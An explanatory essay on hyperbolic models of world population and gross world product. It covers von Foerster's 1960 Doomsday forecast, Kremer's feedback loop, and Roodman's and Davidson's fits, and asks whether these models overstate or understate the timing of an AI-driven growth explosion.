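# Do hyperbolic growth models overstate or understate the speed of an AI-driven acceleration?

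## What is a hyperbolic growth model?

A hyperbolic growth model is an equation for something whose percentage growth rate rises as it gets bigger. Since 1960, researchers have fitted such equations to world population and to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. The fitted curves match long stretches of history surprisingly well, but if extended forward they reach infinity at a definite date, usually around the middle of this century. Nobody expects infinite output, but people have used the same equations to argue that advanced AI could raise economic growth from a few percent a year to tens of percent. The equations could predict this acceleration too early or, less obviously, make it too gradual.

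### Shrinking doubling times

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as a power of the economy's size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table compares two imaginary economies that both start at size 1 and take a century to double for the first time. In the hyperbolic one, the percentage growth rate is proportional to size.

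| Size | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: year reached | Length of the latest hyperbolic doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 years |
| 4 | 200 | 150 | 50 years |
| 8 | 300 | 175 | 25 years |
| 16 | 400 | 187.5 | 12.5 years |
| 32 | 500 | 193.75 | 6.25 years |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 199.8 | about 10 weeks |

The hyperbolic economy's size approaches infinity as year 200 nears, so the model gives no size for that year or any later one. Its doublings take 100 years, then 50, then 25, each half as long as the last, and their total stays below 200 years however many are added. The exponential economy also outgrows every limit eventually, but by year 200 it has only reached size 4. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) retells the economist Robert Solow's joke that exceeding any bound eventually is one thing, and doing so "before Christmas" is quite another.

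### The equation and two timing formulas

The general form, in the notation of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B is the scale effect. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s·y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is s forever and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth is hyperbolic. The table uses B = 1, where doubling the economy doubles its growth rate; with B = 0.5, doubling the economy raises the growth rate by about 41%. (For world output Roodman estimates 0.55.)

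Starting from size y0 at time zero, the solution is

y = (y0^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks as time passes. Since the exponent outside it is negative, y goes to infinity when the bracket hits zero, which happens at the explosion date:

t_c = y0^(−B) / (s·B)

This looks hard to use, because s depends on the units in which one measures the economy. But s·y0^B is just the growth rate at the start, so the expression collapses to something much handier. Any moment can serve as the starting point, and therefore at any moment

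time left to explosion = 1/(B·g)

An economy that grows 2% a year with B = 1 has 50 years left. With B = 0.5 it has 100.

The second formula gives the time that growth takes to climb from one rate to another. When the growth rate is g0, the time left is 1/(B·g0). When it has risen to g1, the time left is 1/(B·g1). The climb takes the difference:

time from g0 to g1 = (1/B)·(1/g0 − 1/g1)

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth of GWP above 30% a year. Going from 3% to 30% takes 30/B years, so 60 years if B is 0.5. Infinity follows less than seven years later. The first year of explosive growth and the explosion date are therefore different dates, though on a chart of the last ten thousand years nobody could tell them apart. (Strictly, g is the continuously compounded rate, and 30% a year enters as about 26%. The correction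 changes the sixty years by a couple of weeks.)

Whatever the value of B, the first doubling of the growth rate takes half of the time left before the explosion. In the example just given, growth takes 33 of the 67 years to rise from 3% to 6%. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on the starting growth rate. If growth starts at 2% instead of 3%, the explosion moves from 67 years away to 100.

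### Why size would speed up growth

A hyperbolic model needs more support than a good fit to the data. The best-known reason to expect hyperbolic growth, given in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people.

Kremer begins with a farming economy in which output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land. With land set to 1, output is A·p^α, where α is below 1. Each extra worker on the same land therefore adds less output than the last, and income per head falls as population rises. Kremer also adopts Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows when income per head is above a subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. Population then settles at the number of people the current technology can feed. Better technology raises income per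 head only temporarily, because population grows until income returns to subsistence. If land earns a third of output, each 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

Now the ideas. Kremer supposes that every person has the same chance of inventing something useful, however many other people there are. Twice the population then produces twice the inventions, and technology's growth rate is proportional to population. But population grows in step with technology. Putting the two together,

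(dp/dt)/p = [r/(1−α)]·p

where r is each person's research productivity. The growth rate of population is proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1.

Inventions may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Kremer considers a version of this objection from the economist Charles Jones, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so the same inventive effort yields a smaller and smaller proportional gain. If land's share is a third, B drops from 1 to about two thirds. Growth then accelerates more gently, but the curve still reaches infinity in finite time.

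In Kremer's population table, which starts a million years ago, growth rises from about 0.03% a year around 5000 BC to 0.06% around the time of Christ, 0.3% in the early eighteenth century and 2.0% in the 1960s. The rise was interrupted in the century of the Mongol invasions, when population stood still, and in that of the Black Death, when it shrank. The simple model cannot explain why growth rates level off at the end of the series. Any two things that rise over millennia will correlate, whatever the cause, so Kremer's other test is perhaps stronger evidence. Among societies that had no technological contact with one another, those that began with more people later had faster growth in both technology and population. This pattern need not hold among countries that exchange ideas. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere.

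Ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. If one farmer uses a field, another cannot, but both can use the same method of crop rotation. Doubling an economy's land, workers and machines is therefore enough to double its output, because the second set can use the same methods as the first. If the methods also improve, output more than doubles. Increasing returns means that doubling all the inputs in question, here including ideas, more than doubles output.

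In Roodman's worked example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it reinvests enough to double everything. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Another round takes output to 1,764, so over the three rounds it has grown by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49.

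The example works only because every input grows when output grows. Davidson calls such inputs accumulable, and counts labour, capital and technology as accumulable for most of the last 10,000 years. In the demographic transition, richer societies began to have fewer children instead of more, and Davidson says labour stopped being accumulable in the late nineteenth century.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

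*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) made the most famous hyperbolic forecast. It predicted that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has just arrived.

Their reasoning ran along different lines from Kremer's. In most species, crowding slows growth: fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply for a while and then level off. People, however, can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole species plays against nature like a single player. A larger population may then be a more capable one, and its growth rate may rise with its numbers. To test this, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve by least squares:

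population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

In the terms used above, B is about 1.01. The fitted population becomes infinite at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and the fit's typical error across two millennia was 7%. They added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the figures of his day, and Napoleon to within 30. They concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, because technology would keep up with the demand for food.

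It is hard to tell how seriously they meant the prediction. The exact day they predicted was von Foerster's birthday. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found that in an earlier version humanity was going to "choke". MacEachern also notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character, defending the equation against indignant letters to *Science*.

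The equation predicted world population well for three decades. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay in which the economist Javier Birchenall points out that hyperbolic growth was more accurate than the conventional demographic projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were consistently too low. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population began to fall behind the curve around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and the gap then grew quickly.

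| Date | Von Foerster's formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.2 to 8.3 |

The actual population figures for 1960 and 1990 come from Kremer's table, and the 2023 figure comes from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July 2026, while the United Nations projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives 8.3 billion.

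The growth rate of population peaked in the 1960s, soon after the paper came out. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). In the same article, the economic demographer Dean Spears argues that the boom came from falling death rates, which can only fall so far, and that families tend to have fewer children once most children survive. This does not quite refute Kremer's loop, since sanitation and the germ theory of disease are also ideas that increased the population. But it explains why such ideas could not keep speeding up population growth. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended cutting the birth rate to about half, and SciTechDaily puts today's global rate at slightly less than half that of 1960.

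The 1960 curve fits only part of the historical record. Yakovenko repeated the fit with data up to 2023 and found that a hyperbola matches the years from about 1700 to 2000 and reaches infinity in 2030, very close to the original date. Before 1700, population followed a slower curve. Consistent with this, the 1960 formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, while Kremer's table has 170 million. Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with a curve that peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion, but that peak already looks doubtful. The UN count has passed that level, although Yakovenko uses a slightly lower series, and the Census Bureau expects growth to continue until 2092.

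At the 2.0% annual growth of the 1960s, the first timing formula puts the explosion about 50 years away for a hyperbola with von Foerster's exponent. Population now grows at 0.83% a year, according to UN figures reported by Statistics Times. At that rate, the same formula puts the explosion 119 years away, in about 2145.

### Start, steepness and peak

A model of an AI-driven acceleration can be wrong about when the acceleration starts, how steeply growth then climbs, or how high growth eventually gets. The distinction hardly matters for von Foerster's forecast, which failed so thoroughly, but it matters here because a model can overstate the acceleration in one respect and understate it in another.

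Suppose an economy now grows at 3% a year, and a model with B = 0.5 predicts that growth will start rising slowly today and reach 30% in 60 years. Suppose that growth instead stays at 3% for 30 years, and then a change in technology sets off an acceleration with B = 2. Growth now takes 15 years to climb from 3% to 30%, so explosive growth arrives in year 45, 15 years earlier than the model predicted. The model would have looked too optimistic for the first 30 years, and anyone who rejected it for that reason would have been unprepared for the acceleration.

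The equation can't be used to predict how high growth will peak, because in it growth rises toward infinity until the curve ends. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette interpret the infinity as the sign of an abrupt change to a new regime, which leaves open how fast growth would be by then. Roodman observes that inventions take time to spread, and that such lags are enough to make output enormous rather than infinite. How enormous depends on limits that the equation leaves out. An economy whose growth will peak at 10% a year and one whose growth will reach 100% can follow the same hyperbola up to 10%, and until then no fit to past data could distinguish them.

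## What happens when the model is fitted to world economic history?

World population fell behind von Foerster's curve around 1993, but output may not have, since fewer people can each produce more. Roodman tested this by fitting a hyperbolic model to gross world product over the last twelve thousand years. Economists usually forecast growth from present conditions. They reason that population growth is slowing and poor countries will eventually finish catching up with rich ones, so world economic growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman wanted to compare this with a forecast based only on how growth has changed as the economy got bigger.

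### Twelve thousand years of output

GWP is population times income per head, and Roodman estimated the two separately. The population figures come from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones up to 1400, and mostly from the economic historian Angus Maddison after that. Maddison is also the source for income per head in the years 1 and 1000 and from 1500 on. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumed a subsistence income, which Maddison put at $400 a year in 1990 prices.

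| Year | Population (millions) | Income per head | GWP (billions) | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 | – |
| 1 | 168 | $467 | $78 | 0.04% |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 | 0.31% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 | 1.4% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 | 1.8% |
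| 2000 | 6,077 | $6,057 | $36,806 | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 | 3.7% |

Until 1500, nearly all growth in GWP is population growth. For the years between Maddison's early estimates, Roodman assumes that income per head rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per head falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although average income in Europe probably rose after the Black Death. Historians dispute how reliable the ancient figures are, and Roodman gives the oldest observations only about a third as much weight as modern ones.

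Rough estimates go back a million years, but Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because the older numbers are conjecture and partly because language, which lets ideas spread quickly, is perhaps only 40,000 to 50,000 years old. After 1950, the preferred fit uses only one observation per decade, plus 2019. Annual data would pick up business cycles, in which output strays from its trend and then returns. Because annual data exist only for the recent, large economy, these reversals would make the estimated scale effect too weak. The full series has 35 intervals between observations.

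### Why random shocks?

The simplest way to fit a hyperbola is to draw a smooth curve and treat each observation's distance from it as an error, but this does not account for the lasting effects of shocks. In a hyperbolic model, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, so every subsequent figure comes out lower. Kremer dealt with this by predicting each observation from the one before, but he added a single error to each interval, whatever its length. This is inconsistent, because two five-year steps, each with its own error, do not compound into the ten-year step that the same method assumes. The inconsistency matters for Roodman's data, where intervals range from nine years to five thousand.

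Roodman therefore lets a small shock hit at every instant, using the branch of calculus that economists use to price stock options:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here Y is GWP, and s·Y^(1+B) is the hyperbolic term. The δ term allows for depreciation, as when machines wear out or people forget techniques. In the last term, dW is a tiny random push, independent of all earlier ones, and σ sets how strong the pushes are.

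Roodman uses the square root for convenience. With it, the substitution X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into one that financial economists had already solved, which gives him an exact formula for the probability of any future GWP given today's. Infinite output also becomes X = 0, which is much easier to handle. But B now controls the size of the shocks as well as the acceleration, and Roodman concedes that this may misstate how random history has been.

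Fitting the model means finding the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the observed history most probable, taking each observation as the starting point for the next. To test the method, Roodman generated thousands of artificial histories with a known B and tried to recover it. The estimates had a typical error of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. This shows that the method works if the equation is true, but not whether the equation is true. For actual world population, Roodman's method gives a B of 0.56, about half of what Kremer's gives.

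### A median explosion date of 2047

For GWP, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 47%. A statistical test firmly rejects the alternative that the growth rate does not depend on the economy's size. Roodman also converts B into a rough measure of whether research gets harder as technology advances, and finds no clear trend over the twelve millennia. But Davidson reports that the same method, applied only to data since the year 1000, implies that research has become considerably harder. By Roodman's conversion, B would then be only about 0.27.

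Starting from the GWP of 2019, the preferred fit puts the median explosion date at 2047. For an economy of that size, the fitted equation gives a growth rate of 7.1% a year. With B at 0.55, the formula from the previous section, 1/(B·g), gives about 25 years until the explosion, and the random shocks add roughly another three. But GWP grew by only 2.9% in 2019. At that rate the formula gives 63 years, which moves the explosion to the early 2080s. In Roodman's equation, expected growth depends only on the size of the economy, so decades of slow growth count as bad luck that has no bearing on the next decade.

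Davidson used Roodman's model to estimate the first year of explosive growth and got a median of 2043, with a 10% chance that it comes by 2034 and a 90% chance by 2065.

Other choices of data give other dates:

| Data | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Oldest GWP figures cut by almost two thirds | 0.49 | 2050 |
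| Oldest GWP figures nearly tripled | 0.62 | 2043 |
| A million years of data, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| A million years of data, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad DeLong's GWP series, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Errors in the ancient figures make surprisingly little difference (in the two rows that alter them, Roodman makes progressively smaller changes to later figures). The treatment of the years since 1950 matters much more. The row that stops in 2000 is perhaps the most telling, because someone using Roodman's method then would have put the explosion 31 years away, and in 2019 the method still put it 28 years away.

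Roodman posted the paper to arXiv in May 2026, but the text dates from June 2020 and the data end in 2019. Nobody appears to have refitted the model to later output figures. Without further shocks, the fitted curve puts growth at about 10% a year in 2026, but actual growth is a few percent. Newer data would therefore probably make the projected date later again.

### Why the range of dates is so narrow

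Roodman's median date for the explosion, when output in the model becomes infinite, is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. That range measures only how precisely the data determine the median, and leaves out the effect of chance events in future decades. This is presumably why Davidson's range for the first year of explosive growth can extend to 2065, two years beyond the end of Roodman's range for infinite output.

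Even Davidson's range is narrow for a forecast of such a drastic economic change. One reason is that the shocks in the model are independent, so good and bad years mostly cancel out within a few decades, and after a slow spell growth can jump straight back to the rate that the economy's size implies. In real data, growth in one period resembles growth in the period before. Davidson also objects that the model doesn't allow for recent history being a better guide to this century than ancient history. Both objections suggest that the explosion could come later than the model predicts, and that the range should be wider.

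The range also leaves out uncertainty about the structure of the model, as Roodman acknowledges in a footnote. His simulations account only for random events and errors in the four parameters. Even when a hyperbola fits the data well, the date at which it reaches infinity can be uncertain. Yakovenko describes how Johansen and Sornette fitted world population with explosion dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, respectively. Moving the date by ten years changed the exponent by only 0.13.

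The same caution applies to the study's most extreme number, a probability of about 10^−69 that no explosion ever comes. With B above zero, the equation doesn't allow growth to settle at 2% forever, so GWP either reaches infinity or decays towards zero. Decay takes over only if GWP falls to where depreciation outweighs reinvestment, which in the preferred fit is about $69 million a year, roughly a millionth of its 2019 level. So 10^−69 is the probability of a run of disasters that shrinks the world economy about a millionfold. If the forecast fails, it will most likely be because growth stays slow, and the equation assigns that outcome zero probability.

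### How well does it fit?

Roodman ran the fitted model 10,000 times, starting from the $1.6 billion world economy of 10,000 BCE. The simulated histories vary enormously. In a plot of twenty of them, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have still not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual gross world product stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This is a good fit, but an unsurprising one, because Roodman chose the parameters to fit this same history.

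A stricter test is to fit the model only to data from before a given date and check how well it predicts the next observation. With data up to 1700, GWP in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the predictions, so the Industrial Revolution was much faster than the earlier record implied. The observations for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the fit by then includes some of the acceleration. Since 1990, four observations in a row have been lower than the model predicted.

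High and low observations come in runs, whereas independent shocks would scatter them at random. According to a statistical test, such a pattern would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The model has therefore been wrong in both directions for long periods, predicting too little growth in the nineteenth century and too much in the last few decades. Because of the earlier errors, the recent ones alone don't show that hyperbolic models overstate growth.

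The fit also gets worse on a longer record. When Roodman includes estimates back to a million years ago, with annual figures after 1950, the model implies a 97.8% chance that early humanity would never reach an explosion, and 98 of 99 simulated histories decay. They tend to decay because GWP starts at $50 million a year, below the $77 million at which, in this fit, growth outweighs depreciation. Roodman offers two explanations. Humanity may have been very lucky, since only a species that had such luck could later study its own growth. The other explanation is that a model with only one variable leaves out the Malthusian recovery of populations that have shrunk.

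The result is fragile. Fitting the model to only one figure per decade after 1950 lowers the estimated chance of no explosion to 61%, with a very large margin of error.

### A second fit

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, offers a simpler check in *Historical economic growth trends*. It compares the economy's size with its growth in DeLong's GWP series, without modeling shocks. Each time the economy doubles, the amount it adds per year rises by a factor of between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75. Constant percentage growth would give a factor of exactly 2, or 2^1, so B is the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, which is between 0.5 and 0.75. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 falls inside this range.

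According to AI Impacts, an economy growing 1% a year would be about 200 years from infinite output under this model. The formula 1/(B·g) gives 200 years for B = 0.5 and 133 years for B = 0.75, so the published figure matches the lower value of B. In Roodman's data, world growth passed 1% a year around 1850. Adding 200 years gives 2050, close to Roodman's date, but adding 133 gives 1983. The dates also depend on the period used. AI Impacts finds that growth between 1300 and 1950 pointed to an explosion in the late twentieth century, while growth between 500 and 1000 pointed to about 2100. The two fits roughly agree on how strongly growth has risen with the size of the economy, which gives some support to the estimates of B, but they are not independent evidence because they draw on overlapping historical estimates.

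### Instability and collapse

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047, because real inventions take time to spread. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) likewise describes a model of innovation that reaches infinity if time is continuous but not if it moves in steps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that a hyperbola may fit closely until the growing quantity nears some upper limit, though neither point implies that the limit is low.

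Roodman concludes from the fit that the world economy is unstable. Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates regardless of output. If every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs. Roodman simulated two such economies that began with the same population but differed by about a third of one percent in their initial technology, capital and skills. One exploded around 1800 and the other decayed.

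An obvious objection to the model is that American income per head has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman answers that economists have no equally natural theory of why growth has been steady. The best candidate for a steady driver is population growth, but in the United States that fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. This is a fair reason not to be confident that steady growth will last, but it is a weaker argument for an imminent explosion, because growth has been steady for two centuries whether or not economists can explain it.

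Instability can also lead to collapse. In another simulation, Roodman took the economy that exploded and changed only its natural resources. These had been fixed, but now they renew at 0.1% a year and production uses them up in proportion to output. While the economy is small, resources accumulate, which brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then output soars, resources plummet, and output falls to almost nothing.

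Roodman picked these numbers for illustration, so the simulation does not estimate the date or probability of a collapse. It does show that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without reaching infinity, so the impossibility of infinite output is no reason to reject accelerating models as a class. Its least realistic feature is that people keep investing and consuming in the same proportions while their resources disappear. Roodman hopes a real society would change course.

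## Growth has been slow since about 1970: how much should that delay the forecast?

Roodman's forecast starts from growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth going into 2020 was about 3%. With B at 0.55, the economy would have to become almost five times larger for the scale effect to raise growth from 3% to 7.1%. That would take 35 years by the timing formula, and the forecast doesn't include this delay.

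Davidson points out that growth rises in this forecast both because of the scale effect and because it rebounds to the rate that the economy's size implies. The rebound occurs because the equation treats the recent shortfall as random.

The last four observations, from 1990 to 2019, all fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the model's predictions. Economists call such persistence serial correlation, and it makes a rebound less safe to assume than it would be after one or two bad years. A forecast that allows for it has to start below 7%, though it is hard to decide how far below.

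### The growth multiplier model

Davidson built an alternative that drops the rebound and keeps the scale effect. His growth multiplier model starts from the latest growth rate, whatever it happens to be, and scales it each time output rises by a set factor. The procedure is simple enough to do by hand:

1. Divide the historical record into periods in which GWP doubles.
2. Divide the average growth rate of each period by that of the period before. The result is a growth multiplier.
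3. Draw one of these multipliers at random and multiply the latest growth rate by it. This gives the growth rate of the next period.
4. Work out how long GWP takes to double at that rate, which gives the date when the next period ends.
5. Add the drawn multiplier to the list, and go back to step 3.

Many repetitions give a range of possible futures. Davidson's preferred version uses periods in which GWP grows by 60%, but doublings are easier to follow. The first two steps, applied to Roodman's series, give these results for the last five centuries (the dates before 1950 are interpolations between sparse observations):

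| Doubling of GWP | Years taken | Average growth | Growth multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1520–1771 | 251 | 0.28% | 1.8 |
| 1771–1871 | 100 | 0.70% | 2.5 |
| 1871–1904 | 33 | 2.1% | 3.0 |
| 1904–1936 | 32 | 2.2% | 1.0 |
| 1936–1962 | 26 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 1962–1977 | 15 | 4.7% | 1.8 |
| 1977–2000 | 23 | 3.1% | 0.66 |
| 2000–2019 | 19 | 3.7% | 1.2 |

Suppose the first draw is 1.2. Growth rises from 3.7% to 4.4%, and at that rate GWP doubles in 16 years, from $74 trillion in 2019 to $147 trillion in 2035. If the next draw is 0.66, growth falls to 2.9% and the next doubling takes 24 years, until 2059. The third draw then multiplies that 2.9% rather than a long-run trend rate.

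Davidson could have used the difference between two growth rates in step 2 instead of their ratio, and he acknowledges that this would have made the forecast date for explosive growth much later. He chose the ratio because it matches the hyperbolic equation, in which each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. That factor is about 1.47 using Roodman's estimate of B, and the historical multipliers average about 1.4. The method would forecast slowing growth if most of the historical multipliers were below 1, so using the ratio doesn't guarantee a forecast of acceleration.

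### Later dates and a much wider range

Davidson reports results for two versions of the model. One is equally likely to draw any historical multiplier, and the other, which he prefers, is less likely to draw older ones. For each model, the table shows the year by which the chance that explosive growth has begun reaches a given level.

| Chance that explosive growth has begun | Roodman's model | Growth multiplier model, old data at full weight | Growth multiplier model, old data discounted |
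|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2035 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2082 | 2093 |
| 70% | 2050 | – | 2200 |
| 90% | 2065 | 2870 | not reached |

In the version with discounting, growth never becomes explosive in about 15% of runs. Removing the rebound moves the median by about forty years but hardly changes the early end of the range.

The reason for this lopsidedness is that a low draw lowers growth and also postpones the next draw. If the model draws 0.66 twice in a row, growth falls to 1.6%, and the two doublings last until 2091. If it draws 2.5 and then 3.0, the multipliers of the nineteenth century, growth reaches 28% and the same two doublings take eleven years. A few lucky draws can thus bring explosive growth very soon, while a few unlucky ones use up a century. (These runs begin in 2019, and growth has since stayed at a few percent, which rules out the fastest of them. The same model started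 today would presumably put the 10% date later than 2036.)

The 15% chance of no explosion comes entirely from step 5. Because each drawn multiplier goes back on the list, a run of slow periods makes further slow periods more likely. Davidson expects this feature to be controversial, but argues that if growth really did slow for the next five periods, anyone refitting the model would include those periods in the data, so a simulation should do the same. Roodman's model, by contrast, would still predict a takeoff shortly after a million years of flat GWP. Without step 5, the 70% date moves from 2200 to 2147, but the median moves only from 2093 to 2090, so the forty or fifty years of delay depends little on this feature.

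### How much should old data count?

Roodman discounts ancient figures only for their uncertainty, but Davidson would discount them even if they were exact, because the forces that drove growth in the Bronze Age may differ from today's. He prefers to multiply an observation's weight by 0.9 for each halving of the economy going back in time. Compared with an observation from 2000, one from 1940 then has 73% of the weight, one from 1820 has 53%, and one from 3000 BCE still has 23%.

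The next table shows how the median date of explosive growth depends on the discount and on the length of the periods.

| Weight kept per halving of the economy | Median, periods of 60% growth | Median, doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 2084 | 2071 |
| 0.95 | 2088 | 2072 |
| 0.9 | 2093 | 2075 |
| 0.85 | 2105 | 2081 |
| 0.8 | 2130 | 2090 |
| 0.75 | 2173 | 2100 |
| 0.7 | 2274 | 2105 |

(The first entry is two years later than the 2082 that Davidson gives elsewhere for the model without discounting, probably because random draws differ from one set of runs to another.)

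Davidson considers discounts of 0.8 and below unreasonable because they let the last fifty years dominate a forecast that covers a much longer time. Within the range he accepts, discounting delays the forecast by at most about twenty years. The length of the periods matters about as much, though he calls this choice fairly arbitrary. At his preferred discount, switching from periods of 60% growth to periods of 100% growth moves the median from 2093 to 2075, so the exact year is not very informative.

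Shorter periods and steep discounts are a particularly bad combination. World growth slowed slightly, from 3.9% a year in 2000–2010 to 3.6% in 2010–2019. Doublings are too long to show this small dip, but shorter periods do show it, and a steep discount then gives it a large influence on the whole forecast. With periods of 30% growth and a discount of 0.7, the median date is 3756.

Another way to reduce the influence of old data is to leave it out. Davidson refitted both models to series that begin at later and later dates:

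| First year of data | Roodman's model, median | Growth multiplier model, median |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 2043 | 2093 |
| 1 CE | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1000 | 2091 | 2082 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Roodman's model fits the series that begin in 1300 or later poorly, so its forecasts from them could easily be off by decades. Even so, dropping old data affects the two models very differently. In Roodman's model, the old data largely determine the growth rate it predicts for today, and dropping the first eleven thousand years delays the median by almost half a century. The growth multiplier model uses the observed growth rate for today and needs history only for the multipliers, so its median stays within about ten years of 2090 as long as the series begins before 1600. Once Roodman's model uses only data from the last thousand years, the two medians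 are less than ten years apart.

However, it isn't obvious that old data should count for less. Davidson says his discount may be an "unhappy compromise". If the old feedback between output, population and ideas does not return, even a 23% weight on Bronze Age data may be too high. If AI systems restored it, the centuries before 1880 might be a better guide than the decades since 1970, and a discount would shift the forecast the wrong way.

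### When the correction goes too far

Any correction for slow growth requires an assumption about how long the slowness will last. The growth multiplier model assumes that it lasts forever. Growth in every later period is proportional to growth in the current one, so if the current rate is half its normal level, all later rates are halved too. If recent growth happens to be unusually low, the model predicts the acceleration too late.

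The timing formula from the first section shows how much is at stake. With B at 0.55 and a start in 2020, growth reaches 30% in these years:

| Growth in 2020 | Year in which growth reaches 30% |
|---|---|
| 3% | 2075 |
| 5% | 2050 |
| 7.1% | 2040 |

Suppose the economy's normal growth rate at its present size is 5%, but a run of bad decades has pushed it down to 3%. If growth soon recovers to 5%, a forecast that starts from 3% is 25 years too late, while Roodman's forecast, which starts from 7.1%, is only ten years too early. In this example, correcting for the slowdown makes the forecast less accurate, because a percentage point changes the forecast date much more at low growth rates than at high ones.

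Davidson thinks Roodman's dates are too early and those of his own growth multiplier model are too late, because he expects at least some return to the long-run trend. He would trust a forecast between the two if AI becomes able to replace human workers very effectively, and conventional projections of steady or slowing growth if it doesn't.

He also describes what a model in between would look like, though he didn't build one. Let R be the part of the growth rate that the economy's size doesn't explain. Then

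R(now) = ε·R(one step earlier) + new random shock

If ε is zero, each shock affects growth only in the step when it occurs, as in Roodman's model. If ε is 1, shocks to growth never fade, roughly as in the growth multiplier model. For values in between, a slump fades gradually.

Suppose growth was 3% in 2020 in an economy whose size implies 7.1%, and the proportional gap between the two rates halves every 20 years. A rough calculation without random shocks then has growth reaching 30% in about 2054. If the gap takes 50 years to halve, which is a very persistent slump by most standards, the date is about 2062. Both dates are well before 2075, so a forecaster who applies the full delay has to believe that the slump will hardly fade.

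The same reasoning applies if recent growth has been unusually high. Part of recent world growth comes from poor countries catching up with rich ones, which can't go on forever. Rich countries have also had one-off gains. Davidson cites an estimate by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues that 20% to 40% of the growth in American output per person over about half a century came from a better allocation of talent, as women and Black Americans entered professions that had been largely closed to them. If the sustainable rate today is 2% rather than 3%, the timing formula moves the first year of explosive growth from 2075 to 2105, so even a forecast that starts from current growth would be too early.

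### Do slumps end?

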